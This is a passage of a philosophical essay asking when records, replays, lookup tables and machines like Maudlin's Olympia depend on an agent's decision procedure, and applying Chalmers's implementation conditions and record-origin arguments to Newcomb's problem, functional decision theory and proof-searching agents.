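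## Counterfactual structure is required

Under the counterfactual requirement, a system runs a procedure only if it would also have gone through the right states from other starting points and on other inputs, even though those runs never take place. Philosophers of computation developed this requirement for a different purpose, which was to explain how a calculator differs from a rock.

### Chalmers's conditions

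A bedside lamp with a push button is a machine with two states, and four lines describe everything it does.

| State now | Button | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Not pressed | Off |
| Off | Pressed | On |
| On | Not pressed | On |
| On | Pressed | Off |

An abstract machine of this sort is a finite-state automaton. The philosopher Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, sets out when a physical object implements one. There must be a mapping from the object's physical states to the machine's formal states, with similar mappings for inputs and outputs. Under these mappings, for every line of the table, being in a state that maps to the line's state and receiving an input that maps to the line's input must reliably cause the object to enter a state that maps to the line's next state and to produce the right output.

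The lamp's switch contains a latch with two positions, which map to "off" and "on". "Every line" includes the lines that nobody uses. If nobody touches the button tonight, the lamp still implements the table, because a press would have turned it on.

Suppose the owner goes on holiday and leaves the lamp on a timer that copies last Tuesday's pattern, on at seven and off at eleven. The two evenings look the same from the street, but the timer bypasses the button, so if a house-sitter pressed it at nine, the lamp would stay on. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) describes this as the difference between an automaton and one of its traces. The lamp on the timer, like a replay, reproduces only the trace. Chalmers makes much the same point about a videotape of a person's life, which might go through the same sequence of states as the person without being a cognitive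 system.

Chalmers made the conditions this strict because Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that, with enough freedom in choosing the mapping, one can find almost any computation in a rock or a wall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 stand for 0, and the other two stand for 1, the rock has apparently computed the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1. But a rock at temperature T in the evening might well cool down, so being at T doesn't reliably lead to T+1.

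The requirement also rules out a replay imagined by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In his example, all the connections between a brain's neurons are cut, and a cartridge next to each neuron stimulates it at exactly the moment its neighbours would have. Maudlin (1989) points out in *Computation and Consciousness* that in the intact brain, neuron B would not have fired if neuron A had not. In the disconnected brain, B fires whether or not A does, so the brain no longer runs the same program even though every neuron fires on schedule.

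### Tables and inner states

A lookup table is harder to exclude than a replay, because a full compiled table does respond to its input. If the agent's procedure is a single step from situation to action, the table meets every condition.

Chalmers admits that a table may meet the counterfactual requirement even when the automaton has many inner states. Suppose an object does nothing but record every input it receives. Someone can map each possible record to the state the automaton would be in after those inputs, and all the required conditionals then come out true. A device that always outputs zero, if it also had an input record and a dial, could then count as implementing a program that works out whether a number is prime and outputs zero either way. The dial's settings can stand for states that the record never reaches. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive, and it suggests that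 a giant table like Block's might implement every automaton with the same outputs.

The remedy is to describe machines whose states have parts, which Chalmers calls combinatorial-state automata. The overall state of such an automaton is a list of values, one for each component. Each component must correspond to its own region of the physical object, and the automaton's rules must determine each component's next value from the current values. For an automaton with 1,000 components and ten possible values for each, Chalmers estimates that an arbitrary set of physical states would have less than a one in (10^1000)^(10^1000) chance of satisfying the rules.

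Suppose the agent's procedure stores the expected value of one-boxing ($990,000) in one place and the expected value of two-boxing ($11,000) in another, and then compares them. If a technician changed the $990,000 to $5,000, the comparison would favor two-boxing. The full compiled table has nowhere to make this change, so it does not meet the counterfactual requirement for inner states, although its outputs are right for every situation. A replay does contain the $990,000, but changing it would not affect the comparison.

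Chalmers notes that a system could get around this restriction if every component copied the full history of every other component, because a suitable mapping could then again make it count as an implementation. With three components, such a system would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after a hundred steps, so no one will encounter one in practice.

Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, thinks the loophole is more serious, because an ordinary weighing scale can exploit it. Suppose each weight is twice as heavy as the one before, so that the pointer's position shows which weights are on the scale. Someone can treat each combination of weights as a binary number and label the pointer positions "prime" or "not prime" accordingly. The scale then seems to test for primes. The labeller can even choose, for each weight, whether its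 presence means 1 or 0, so an empty scale can "compute" that seventeen is prime.

Mallah's solution is to require that the physical state behind a component reveal no more about the earlier values that produced it than the component's own formal value does. The scale fails this requirement because its pointer reveals which number someone tested, while the answer "prime" does not.

### Olympia

If the requirement is right, what a system is computing now depends partly on what it would do in circumstances that don't arise. Maudlin's 1989 paper uses this to argue against computational theories of consciousness, which hold that a system is conscious because it runs the right program. His argument differs from Putnam's because, as Klein observes in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, Maudlin assumes that suitable counterfactual restrictions do stop rocks from implementing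 every computation, and argues that computational theories still face a problem.

The argument has three premises.

- *Supervenience*: two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same conscious experience over that period, if they have any.
- *Sufficiency*: for a conscious state such as a toothache, there is some program and some input such that any machine running that program on that input, through a certain sequence of states, has the toothache.
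- *Necessity*: a system can have a conscious state only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.

In support of the supervenience premise, Maudlin points out that experiences have dates. Sam has a toothache at 12:05, and it is natural to think that this depends only on what is going on in Sam's brain then. It would be very strange if someone could end the toothache by putting in the room an inert object that had no effect on Sam.

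Maudlin then looks for the machine that could run the toothache program with the least activity. He starts with Klara, an ordinary machine that runs it. Klara is a Turing machine, which reads and changes symbols on a tape one place at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. It could be made of anything, but Maudlin imagines clockwork, with a row of water troughs as the tape. A full trough is one symbol and an empty trough is the other. Maudlin doesn't rely on the intuition that clockwork and water can't have toothaches, since it is just as mysterious how neurons can.

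Maudlin rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara visits them on the relevant input. Wherever Klara goes back to an earlier trough, a pipe joins that trough to a duplicate further along. A simple arm can now complete the run in a single pass from left to right. Its hose fills the troughs that Klara would have filled, and the arm knocks the plugs out of those that Klara would have emptied. Barriers keep the water out of the rest.

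The arm makes the right changes in the right order, but it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. Maudlin says that if it computes anything, it computes a constant function. The arm replays Klara's run, so by the necessity premise it has no toothache.

To restore the missing counterfactuals, Maudlin attaches a float to each trough and adds copies of Klara. A run that visits four troughs has five copies. A block of wood between the gears holds each copy still in the state Klara had reached at that point of the run, and a chain connects the block to the float. If a trough is full when it should be empty, or empty when it should be full, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, the arm stops, and that copy of Klara takes over. The fifth copy starts when the arm has passed the last trough.

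Maudlin calls the whole assembly Olympia. Whatever its input, Olympia goes through the states the program prescribes, so it seems to satisfy the requirement fully. Chalmers's extra condition about parts may not rule Olympia out, because he treats a Turing machine's head as one component and each tape square as another, and Olympia's troughs are also separate from the rest of its machinery.

When Olympia runs on the original input, the arm moves from left to right, latches open, and every float stays where it is. The copies of Klara do nothing, and their gears may not even be touching. By the sufficiency premise, Olympia has a toothache. But the physical activity is the same as when the arm worked alone, and the arm alone had no toothache. This contradicts the supervenience premise.

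Maudlin gives two versions in which the change is tiny, to answer the suspicion that so much extra clockwork must make some physical difference. In one, somebody hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy. It touches nothing, but if a float pulled out the wooden block, the gears would close on the metal and jam. Olympia no longer has the right counterfactuals, so the toothache should be gone. In the other, the chains slowly rust until they would break if a float pulled on them. From that run on, there should be no toothache, although nothing in the machine moves differently.

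Maudlin also argues that a difference in counterfactuals need not be a difference in physical activity. Suppose a ball always takes the same path through a pinball machine, and someone removes a few pins that it never comes near. Removing them changes what would have happened if the ball had started differently, but not how the ball actually rolls.

Maudlin concludes that no computational theory of consciousness can work, because such a theory needs the sufficiency premise and would be empty without the necessity premise. However, he allows that running a certain kind of program might still be *necessary* for a mind, as long as the system's activity directly supports the program's counterfactuals, which Olympia's activity doesn't.

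### Where the argument might fail

The most direct reply is to give up the supervenience premise. Maloney (1999), in *Re*, a message in an online discussion of implementation, argues that determining what a machine computes requires considering the whole machine, including the parts that play no role on a particular run. The pieces of metal turn Olympia into a replay device, so they change its program. Maloney adds that programs range continuously from one that can handle any input to one that breaks on every input but one.

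Mallah defends the same reply by noting that idle parts still obey the laws of physics. A gear that stays still because the forces on it cancel would move if they did not cancel. This is true, and it explains how idle parts can affect what a machine computes, but it does little to explain how they could affect whether something hurts. Mallah accepts that the dispute rests on two competing intuitions, one about idle machinery and one about the importance of if-then relationships to a mind.

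In his 1991 reply to Maudlin, Eric Barnes argued that a machine is computing only if what is on its tape helps to cause what it does next. Nothing in the troughs drives Olympia's arm while it moves. So Olympia isn't running the program on the original input, the sufficiency premise doesn't apply, and there is no toothache with or without the copies. Barnes can keep the supervenience premise and reject Maudlin's assumption that the right counterfactuals are enough for running a program. This seems to be a good reply, though it concedes much of what Maudlin's argument was meant to establish, namely that counterfactual structure isn't enough by itself.

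Colin Klein also looks for the computation in the active parts, but describes it in terms of dispositions. On a dispositional account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a system implements a step of a computation only if that step manifests one of the system's dispositions. A rock at temperature T has no disposition to get warmer, because it's the sun that warms it. A system that has the dispositions it needs for only some inputs can run a program on those inputs without extra machinery for the rest.

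For Klein, the copies of Klara are superfluous to what happens on the original input. Klein keeps the supervenience premise and rejects the assumption that running a program on one input requires the right response to every input. The arm seems to be disposed only to travel to the right and squirt water, not to respond to the troughs. If so, the dispositional account gives the same answer about Olympia as Barnes does.

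Hardcastle argues in *Conscious Computations* that the premises are compatible. She describes a water machine for multiplying two numbers, and supposes that one of the numbers always happens to be zero. The machine only ever empties tanks, so it looks as if it computes a constant function. To say that it is multiplying, one has to point to idle floats and tanks that would come into use if both numbers were above zero. By Maudlin's reasoning, a computational theory of multiplication would therefore be impossible, which is absurd.

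According to Hardcastle, Maudlin confuses a particular computation with the program it belongs to. The computation depends only on the machine's current activity, but running the program also involves what the machine would do with other inputs. Similarly, a particular experience depends only on current activity, but being a conscious system requires more. Hardcastle accepts that the arm alone would then have the toothache, without being a conscious system. Hardcastle also accepts that if the wind blew the leaves in Hardcastle's garden into a pattern that matched Hardcastle's brain state on waking that morning, the leaves would briefly have the same experience.

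This amounts to dropping the necessity premise for individual experiences, and many people will find the leaves too hard to accept. The multiplication example is more persuasive about multiplication than about experience. Few people would object if idle parts helped determine whether a machine multiplies, because nobody expects to learn that from watching it handle a single pair of numbers.

### Taking the unused parts away

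Maudlin adds idle machinery to a replay. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) instead starts with a working program and removes whatever it isn't using. Bishop begins with a machine of Alan Turing's, a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless a brake is on. A full description of the wheel has branches, because the next position depends on the brake. If the brake is sure to stay off, the description needs no branches, and the wheel just cycles through its three positions.

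Bishop then imagines a robot that runs a program of the kind Chalmers would accept as conscious. It only ever sees a red square, reports the colour, and has a vivid experience of red. Bishop deletes each branch that the program doesn't take. After enough deletions, the robot can only step through a single fixed sequence of states, like clockwork.

If the experience of red has faded or vanished by the end, some deletion must have begun the change. But each deletion removed only states that the robot never entered, so Bishop concludes that the experience is the same throughout. The case therefore supports Maudlin's supervenience premise, and Bishop uses it to revive Putnam's attack. He argues that if the robot is conscious, then so is any open physical system, because a mapping like Putnam's can match that system's states to the same sequence.

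Chalmers objected to Bishop that the final robot is no longer sensitive to its input. Bishop answers that the original robot could lose this sensitivity too. If the link from its camera broke and left the image of a red square permanently in its memory, the program would keep processing the same data, and the robot would presumably have the same experience.

Bishop's answer seems weak. The broken link cuts the *robot* off from its surroundings, but the program would still respond if the image in memory changed. Chalmers had already made a similar point about a person who can't see, hear or move. If inputs are things like stimulation of the visual cortex, such a person still has inputs and would respond to them.

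Mallah disputes the reasoning from small steps. Suppose surgeons remove a brain piece by piece and, by extraordinary luck, feed the remaining part exactly the signals the missing pieces would have sent. The remaining part behaves just as before, so the person can't notice a change at any stage. Yet a few remaining neurons can't have the experiences of a whole brain. Consciousness must therefore be able to shrink without anyone noticing, and Mallah thinks this could also happen during Bishop's deletions. This blocks the inference from "no noticeable change" to "no change", but it doesn't explain why deleting an unused branch should have any effect.

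Michael Muhlestein's case of a cellular automaton with a recording projected onto it also challenges the counterfactual requirement. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on the current states of its neighbours. Suppose a projector shines a recording of an earlier run onto the grid, and each cell takes whatever state the light gives it. If the recording matches, every cell goes through the states it would have gone through anyway, but its neighbours no longer affect its state. This case is less clear evidence for the supervenience premise than Olympia is, because the light is a new physical cause.

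Mallah describes a similar but cleaner case, in which a monitor outside a computer would correct any departure from a set sequence but never has to. The monitor never touches the computer, yet its presence makes the computer's counterfactuals wrong. Mallah leaves the monitor out of the mapping and treats what it does as a fixed series of inputs. The computer then implements a closely related computation, and is presumably just as conscious as it would be without the monitor. This works because the computer's own steps still cause one another. It wouldn't work for Olympia's arm, because the arm's steps never caused one another.

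### From toothaches to predictions

Maudlin and the critics were arguing about consciousness, and none of them proposed the following application to Newcomb's problem.

The supervenience premise doesn't carry over to subjunctive dependence. It seems odd for idle parts to affect a toothache because a toothache is an event that happens at a particular time. Subjunctive dependence is instead a fact about how things would differ if something else did, as when the calculators in Paris and Tokyo depend on the same sum. Maudlin grants that the more dispositional a property is, the easier it is to hold that it depends on a system's idle parts as well as its activity.

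Maudlin is reluctant to exempt even intelligence, because intelligence appears in particular acts. He thinks it would be odd if Olympia solved a problem intelligently with the pieces of metal absent but stupidly with them in place. This bears on whether Olympia *decides* anything, and therefore on whether it is an instance of the agent's decision procedure. But the predictor needs only the right answer from Olympia, as it does from Block's table.

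So an FDT agent can consistently say that Olympia depends on its procedure when the copies are attached and not when the arm works alone. But this seems to be the wrong distinction, as a version of the archive case can show.

Suppose Klara runs the agent's decision procedure. A month ago, technicians gave Klara a description of today's situation, and the run ended by filling the last trough, which means "one box". They then built an arm to reproduce the run. This morning the predictor started the arm, checked the last trough and put the million in the opaque box. Because the arm completes the whole run, the last copy of Klara has nothing left to compute. Assume also that nobody makes a mistake.

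| What the predictor consults | Answer today | Answer if the clear box held $990,000 | What could make today's answer "two boxes"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm alone | One box | One box | Technicians setting the arm differently |
| Arm with working copies | One box | Two boxes | Technicians setting the arm differently |
| Arm with jammed copies | One box | None, because the copy jams | Technicians setting the arm differently |

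The working copies make a difference only in the third column, which concerns an input counterfactual. If the description mentioned $990,000, a float would move and a copy of Klara would work out the new answer. FDT, however, needs the output counterfactual, in which the procedure returns "two boxes" on the description actually in the troughs.

With that description in place, no float moves and none of the copies starts, so it makes no difference what the copies would have returned. The answer comes from the arm, which would have given a different one only if the technicians had built it differently. Presumably they would have, if last month's run had ended in "two boxes". That connection between the run and the answer goes through the arm's history, and it is the same whether the copies work, jam or are absent.

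An agent that ignores this can lose a lot of money. Suppose it treats Olympia as depending on its procedure only when the copies work. It then takes one box when they work and both when they would jam. In the version with the metal, the description that Klara received last month must have mentioned the pieces of metal, or it wouldn't have been the same input. So last month's run also ended in "two boxes", the opaque box is empty, and the agent leaves with $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 it would have had without the metal.

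A causal decision theorist won't count the missing $999,000 against the agent's choice, since the box was already empty when the agent chose, but that theorist takes both boxes in either version. Anyone who takes one box when the copies work has to explain why something that never affects the machinery should change the decision, and the input counterfactuals don't explain this.

The agent can test the copies on other situations, just as it could test the rows of the full table, but these tests give evidence about the copies and not about the arm. Suppose a saboteur altered the arm so that it left the last trough empty. Olympia would still match the agent in every other situation, but would return "two boxes" today whatever the agent's procedure returned. By Chalmers's conditions, this Olympia no longer implements the procedure, because one transition is wrong.

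Chalmers's conditions don't supply the counterfactual that FDT uses, even for a re-run, where Klara works through today's description from the beginning and there is no arm. In this case Klara satisfies all of the conditions, and almost everyone who accepts FDT would say that Klara's answer depends on the agent's procedure.

The lamp shows why. Its table specifies that a press turns it on when it is off, and also what the lamp would have done if nobody had pressed the button. But suppose the table itself had specified that a press leaves the lamp off. Chalmers's conditions imply only that a lamp with the actual latch wouldn't implement that other table, not that the latch would have been different.

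In the same way, Klara's gears lead from today's description to "one box". If we hold the gears fixed and suppose that the procedure returns "two boxes", then Klara doesn't run the procedure. Under FDT, the agent instead supposes that Klara still runs it, so Klara's answer changes too. The agent can use Chalmers's conditions to identify which systems run its procedure today, and FDT adds the rule that their outputs all change together. That rule may be good, but it isn't part of what it means to implement a computation.

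The card and the founder's sign also fail the counterfactual requirement, but only the card depends on what the procedure returned. If the procedure had returned "two boxes" a month ago, the technicians would have written that on the card, and the sign over the door would still read "one box".

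## Origin decides

The card and the founder's sign differ in where their words came from. According to the view that origin decides, a record can depend on the agent's decision procedure without running it, but something else must have run the procedure earlier, and the result must have fixed what the record contains.

The simplest example is a scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays, which she can do without knowing how to add. Yudkowsky and Soares say her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, since "if it output something different, she would write something different".

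Now suppose the calculator in Tokyo is working on the same sum. No signal from Tokyo reaches the scribe, but her note will still match the Tokyo display, because a logical link connects the sum to both calculators and an ordinary causal link connects the Paris display to the note. The archive case has the same structure. Last month's run corresponds to the Paris calculator, the technician who wrote the card corresponds to the scribe, and today's agent corresponds to the Tokyo calculator.

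Anyone can test the causal link without supposing anything impossible. Someone could rig the Paris display to show 7337 and see whether the scribe writes 7337, though the correct sum would still be 7336. Someone could rig the technicians' screen to show "two boxes" and check what they write on the card. Only the link from the procedure to last month's run needs an output counterfactual. FDT's defenders already accept that link when the predictor runs the procedure on the morning of the choice, so they have little reason to reject it when the run happened a month ago and somebody wrote down the answer.

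### Death's appointment book

Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to a written record in their version of Death in Damascus, a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper popularized among decision theorists in 1978. An agent meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for it tomorrow. Death, who predicts everyone perfectly from a detailed past observation of the world, works from an appointment book that lists people, days and places. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, which costs the equivalent of $1,000. It values survival at $1,000,000, and it survives only if it is not in the place listed in the book.

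A CDT agent treats the entry in the book as fixed. If it expects to stay, it concludes that the entry is probably Damascus, so it would rather flee. Once it expects to flee, it would rather stay. The decision theorist James Joyce endorses a procedure that stops this switching when both options look equally good. Let p be the probability that the entry is Damascus. Staying is then worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 and fleeing is worth p × $1,000,000 − $1,000, and the two are equal when p is 0.5005. The agent therefore flees to Aleppo almost half the time, and when it does, Death is waiting there.

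When an FDT agent imagines making a different choice, it imagines "a world in which Death's book has different writing in it". It expects to die in either city, so it stays and saves the $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares then offer the agent a truly random coin for $1. An agent that tosses the coin to choose a city has a 50% chance of surviving, because Death can't predict the toss. The coin is worth about $499,500 to the agent, allowing for the 50% chance that it will have to pay for the journey. The CDT agent turns it down because it calculates that it has at least a 50% chance of surviving without it. On the view that origin decides, the coin helps because the entry in the book came from a prediction of what the agent's procedure would return, and not from the coin.

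### The telephone argument

Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* makes an argument about the origin of much larger records. A "GLUT" is a giant lookup table, here one with the same inputs and outputs as a human brain. If someone connected it to a body, the body would write philosophy papers about consciousness, although the table only looks up stored answers. Yudkowsky asks where the papers come from.

Yudkowsky traces improbability to its source, much as the physicist Richard Feynman and his father traced energy in a game they played when Feynman was a child. His father would ask what made a toy move, and they would follow the energy from the toy's spring to the boy who wound it, then to the boy's food and finally to the sun. Hardly any of the possible tables would match a human brain, so if someone has one that does, something must explain how they got it.

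The obvious explanation is that someone started with a full description of a brain and worked out its response to every possible input. Yudkowsky thinks this would have created an enormous number of conscious people, most of whom would have gone mad because their surroundings made no sense. The papers therefore come from a conscious mind, and the table only passes them on, as a cellphone would.

Yudkowsky then considers a bin that contains every possible table. If someone reaches in and deliberately takes out the one that matches a human brain, whatever guided the selection probably had to be conscious. The table is still like a cellphone, but it's one step further from the speaker. (A table that somebody picks by pure luck is a different problem.)

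The essay is about consciousness and doesn't discuss Newcomb's problem, so applying its argument to decisions is an inference. The inference works fairly well for a full compiled table. With twenty yes-or-no features and two actions, there are 2^1,048,576 possible tables. If the agent's choices follow no simple pattern and a table matches all of them, the agent's procedure almost certainly ran somewhere in the table's history. But if the choices follow a simple pattern, someone could have filled in the same table from a much shorter rule.

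The argument is much weaker for the card. Only two answers could be written on it, and a coin toss would match the agent half the time, so a match needs almost no explanation. The agent has to rely on the archive's paperwork or track record instead. If the archive has cards for a hundred agents and 99 of the cards are right, that is good evidence, because coin tosses would do at least that well only about once in 10^28 attempts.

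Yudkowsky's bin also shows that a record can depend on a run that didn't produce any of its words. Suppose the technicians have two preprinted cards, "one box" and "two boxes", and file the correct one after the run. The run didn't affect the text on either card, but it determined which card is in the drawer, and the predictor uses that card. An FDT agent should treat the card as if the technicians had written it by hand.

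### A graph for records

The archive case has two chains of dependence, which start in the same place.

- Procedure's output → last month's run → card → contents of the opaque box
- Procedure's output → today's action

The agent's winnings depend on the contents of the box and on today's action. Yudkowsky and Soares write the rules for the two theories as

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

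FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E is the expected value, V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is its beliefs and G is its graph. As before, "do" changes one variable and whatever is downstream of it in the graph.

Suppose for now that the clerks never make mistakes. The FDT agent sets the procedure's output to "one box". Last month's run then returns "one box", the card records that output, the predictor fills the opaque box, and the agent takes it and gets $1,000,000. If the agent sets the output to "two boxes", the same arrows lead to an empty opaque box and $1,000.

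The CDT agent starts with today's action instead. No arrow leads from the action back to the procedure, so the card and the box stay as they were.

The CDT agent cuts the link to the earlier run, so it imagines that a deterministic procedure returned one answer last month and a different answer today on the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent is only asking what its action causes, and that the action causes nothing in the archive.

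Mistakes weaken the link between the run and the box, but it takes a lot of them to change FDT's recommendation. Suppose clerks keep replacing the card with a fresh copy, and each copying has an independent 1% chance of reversing the answer. After k copyings, the probability that the card is right is

R = (1 + 0.98^k) / 2

The agent should take one box as long as R is above 0.5005, which requires 0.98^k to be above 0.001. This holds for up to 341 copyings.

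Before the run, a CDT agent cares about the link too. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would eagerly accept a binding commitment to take one box if the commitment took effect before the prediction. In the archive case with its original 1% error rate, this commitment would raise the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 for it. After the technicians had finished the run, the same agent would pay nothing.

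They add that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would stop following CDT in future problems but continue to follow it in problems already under way. Suppose that before the rewrite, the technicians correctly worked out what the rewritten agent would do and wrote that on the card. The rewritten agent would still take both boxes, because the card is older than the rewrite. An FDT agent would take one box, because the technicians got the answer on the card by working out what its procedure returns.

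### Which runs count?

A record can come from a run of the right procedure without depending on the result. Suppose an archivist replaced every "two boxes" card with a "one box" card. The agent's card may be the original, but it would be a "one box" card whatever the run had returned. The agent should take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, as it would if the predictor relied on the founder's sign.

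The input matters as well. Suppose a clerk pulls the wrong card, from a run in which the clear box held $990,000. The FDT agent's procedure returned "two boxes" on that input, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. FDT's equation has a separate variable for the procedure's output on each input, so an agent that sees $1,000 in the clear box changes only the variable for $1,000. The output for $990,000, which the card records, stays the same. If the agent knows about the mix-up, it should take both boxes and get $1,000 instead of nothing.

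Some differences between inputs shouldn't matter, though. Suppose the opaque box was blue in last month's description and is green today. If the procedure discards the colour before it compares the options, both runs perform the same calculation, and a different result would change both answers.

Soares similarly distinguishes a person from the much smaller decision algorithm they use on simple problems. A predictor might be unable to predict what picture someone would draw but still work out that they will take one box. On this account, the agent should check whether the calculation behind its choice had the same input last month, even if other parts of the description have changed. If the agent let the colour of the box influence its choice, it would lose this connection to the card.

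Suppose programmers changed the agent's code last week. If they changed only the layout of its reports, the card still came from the same decision procedure. But if they replaced a CDT procedure with an FDT one, the card shows the old procedure's output, "two boxes". The new program descends from the old one, but nothing the new one returns would have changed the old run, so the new agent should take both boxes.

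If the agent doesn't know what the programmers changed, the earlier calculation for an uncertain arrow applies. The agent should take one box if the chance that the update left the relevant calculation unchanged is more than about 1 in 980.

### Predictors that use past behaviour

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a predictor doesn't need to run or represent the agent's procedure. It might know where the agent comes from, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. It might also have painted the clear box in the agent's favourite colour, or know how the agent has acted before. MacAskill thinks FDT would most naturally treat all of these as mere correlations and recommend taking both boxes, so it would fail to one-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate it.

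Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill replied that FDT would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes its forecasts.

If origin decides, MacAskill's examples need different answers. Suppose the predictor checks only passports and fills the opaque box for every Scot. A Scot who knows this should take both boxes and collect $1,001,000, because no run of the Scot's decision procedure affected the passport. A prediction based on past behaviour is different, because the agent's earlier choices may be outputs of the procedure it is using now.

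Defenders of FDT have argued about this last case on internet forums. One side held that a predictor that uses only observed past behaviour falls outside Yudkowsky and Soares's definition because it never computes the agent's function, even though the effect is the same. The other side answered with the example of a predictor that has watched the agent play 100 earlier games and forecasts one-boxing if and only if the agent took one box in more than 50 of them.

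This predictor only calculates a percentage. But the agent's procedure produced every choice in the tally, so arrows run from the procedure to the earlier choices, then to the tally, the forecast and the box. A procedure that returns "one box" has a tally of 100 and gets $1,000,000 today, while one that returns "two boxes" has a tally of zero and gets $1,000. The predictor is much like the scribe, who also writes down outputs without computing them.

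In the same example, an agent that knows the rule could take one box only slightly more than half the time, so that the predictor always fills the opaque box. If it takes one box in 51 of every 100 games and both boxes in the rest, it averages $1,000,490 per game. But a deterministic procedure can vary its choice only if something in its input changes, such as the game number. Its earlier choices are then outputs for different inputs. If 51 of the first 100 choices were one-boxing, the opaque box is full in game 101 whatever the agent does, so the agent should take both boxes if that game is the last.

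This may explain much of the disagreement. Those who doubted the dependence were thinking of an agent that can change its strategy between games. Their opponents agreed that the dependence is at best partial if the agent's code changes or if the agent uses the history of earlier games as an input. So both sides could accept that the tally depends on today's output only if the procedure treats today's game as the same problem as the earlier ones.

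A long series of games is also a poor way to distinguish FDT from CDT. A CDT agent has a causal reason to take one box in the early games, because doing so leads the predictor to fill later boxes. The theories can disagree in the last game, where the choice can't affect any later boxes.

MacAskill's broader complaint is that FDT is only a "promissory note" until someone explains its counterfactuals. Looking at a record's origin doesn't supply that explanation, but it does reduce what needs explaining. FDT still needs an account of how the earlier run depends on the procedure, while the link from that run to the box is ordinary causation.

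### The earliest instance

According to Soares, this kind of control can't reach anything from before the agent's earliest instance. An agent that exists at several times can control what comes after each of its instances, and some of what comes after an early instance may lie in the past of a later one. The card can depend on the procedure without anything travelling backwards in time, because last month's run came before the card, but the sign can't, because the founder painted it a century before anyone ran the procedure.

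Soares credits this control to the shared algorithm, not to the agent running it today. Suppose someone uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the result. Later, someone else works out whether 1331 is prime and checks division by 7 along the way. It would be odd to say the longer calculation caused the bet, although both people relied on the same arithmetic. Similarly, today's agent didn't cause the card, but it is running the algorithm that the card came from.

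An algorithm can be older than the agent that uses it. Suppose a reader of Nozick's 1969 article followed the same steps as today's agent and wrote "one box" in the margin, and a predictor now fills the opaque box according to that note. Soares's account implies that the note depends on the agent's algorithm, even if engineers built the agent fifty years later. The agent therefore can't tell from the note's age alone whether the note depends on its algorithm. It would have to know whether the reader followed the same reasoning or only reached the same answer, which again raises MacAskill's question of when two processes run the same algorithm.

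Soares also counts a predictor's accurate reasoning about an algorithm's result as an instance of the algorithm. This is a generous use of "instance", since such reasoning might skip most of the algorithm's steps. But it explains how Death's book fits within the limit, because Death has to work out where the agent will go before writing the entry. Death's original observations of the world came before that forecast, and an FDT agent holds them fixed when it imagines a different entry in the book, even though they contain everything Death needs to make the forecast.

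The limit also holds for an imagined offer that seems to break it. A benefactor will pay the agent $1,000,000 if the state of the world one minute ago logically implied that the agent would raise its hand now, and someone else will pay it $1,000 to keep its hand down. FDT recommends raising the hand, which appears to give the agent control over a fact about the world before it made the decision. But the benefactor must find out what that earlier state implied before paying, by calculating what the agent will do or by watching it. Either way, the payment comes after an instance of the agent's procedure, as the card did.

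## What the agent can infer decides

In the archive examples so far, somebody had to supply FDT's graph before the agent could choose. Between 2009 and 2012, a few contributors to the forum LessWrong developed a decision theory that starts without a graph. The agent has a description of the world and of its own program, and it works out what depends on its choice. On this view, the card depends on the choice if the agent can deduce one entry by assuming that it takes one box and a different entry by assuming that it takes two.

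Soares and Fallenstein treat graphs and proof search as two attempts to formalize decisions with "counterpossibles", which are impossible suppositions. Output counterfactuals are one kind of counterpossible.

### Finding what a choice controls

Yudkowsky suggested that a decision might control the world at more points than the agent's actual location. According to *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010), this led people to look for the right graph to put into each problem. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) proposed that the agent find the dependencies itself, an approach that became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

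Dai's agent knows its own source code, S, and treats the universe as a program that it has preferences about how to run. It considers what would follow from each output S could return on its present input. Some consequences are easy to trace, because any program that calls S will receive that output. But the choice also has consequences for a program that never runs S, since that program might call a different routine, S′, that always gives the same output as S. Dai also allows for a routine that matches S on only some inputs, which would cover a one-entry table.

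No agent can work out every logical consequence of its choice. Dai therefore assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that assigns probabilities to the consequences, and left open how it works.

### The proof-searching agent

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, replaced this subroutine with a search for proofs. The world is a short program, world(), that returns the agent's winnings. The agent is another program, agent(), that returns 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both. With the variables renamed, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

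```python
def world():
    clear = 1000
    opaque = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 2:
        return opaque + clear
    return opaque
```

The predictor fills the opaque box by running the agent's program, and the last three lines pay the agent according to what it actually does. The agent can read all this code and its own, and chooses in three steps.

1. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() returns a, then world() returns u".
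2. It finds the statement with the largest u.
3. It returns the a from that statement.

Two of these statements have short proofs that use only the code of world(): world() returns 1,000,000 if agent() returns 1, and it returns 1,000 if agent() returns 2. The agent therefore returns 1.

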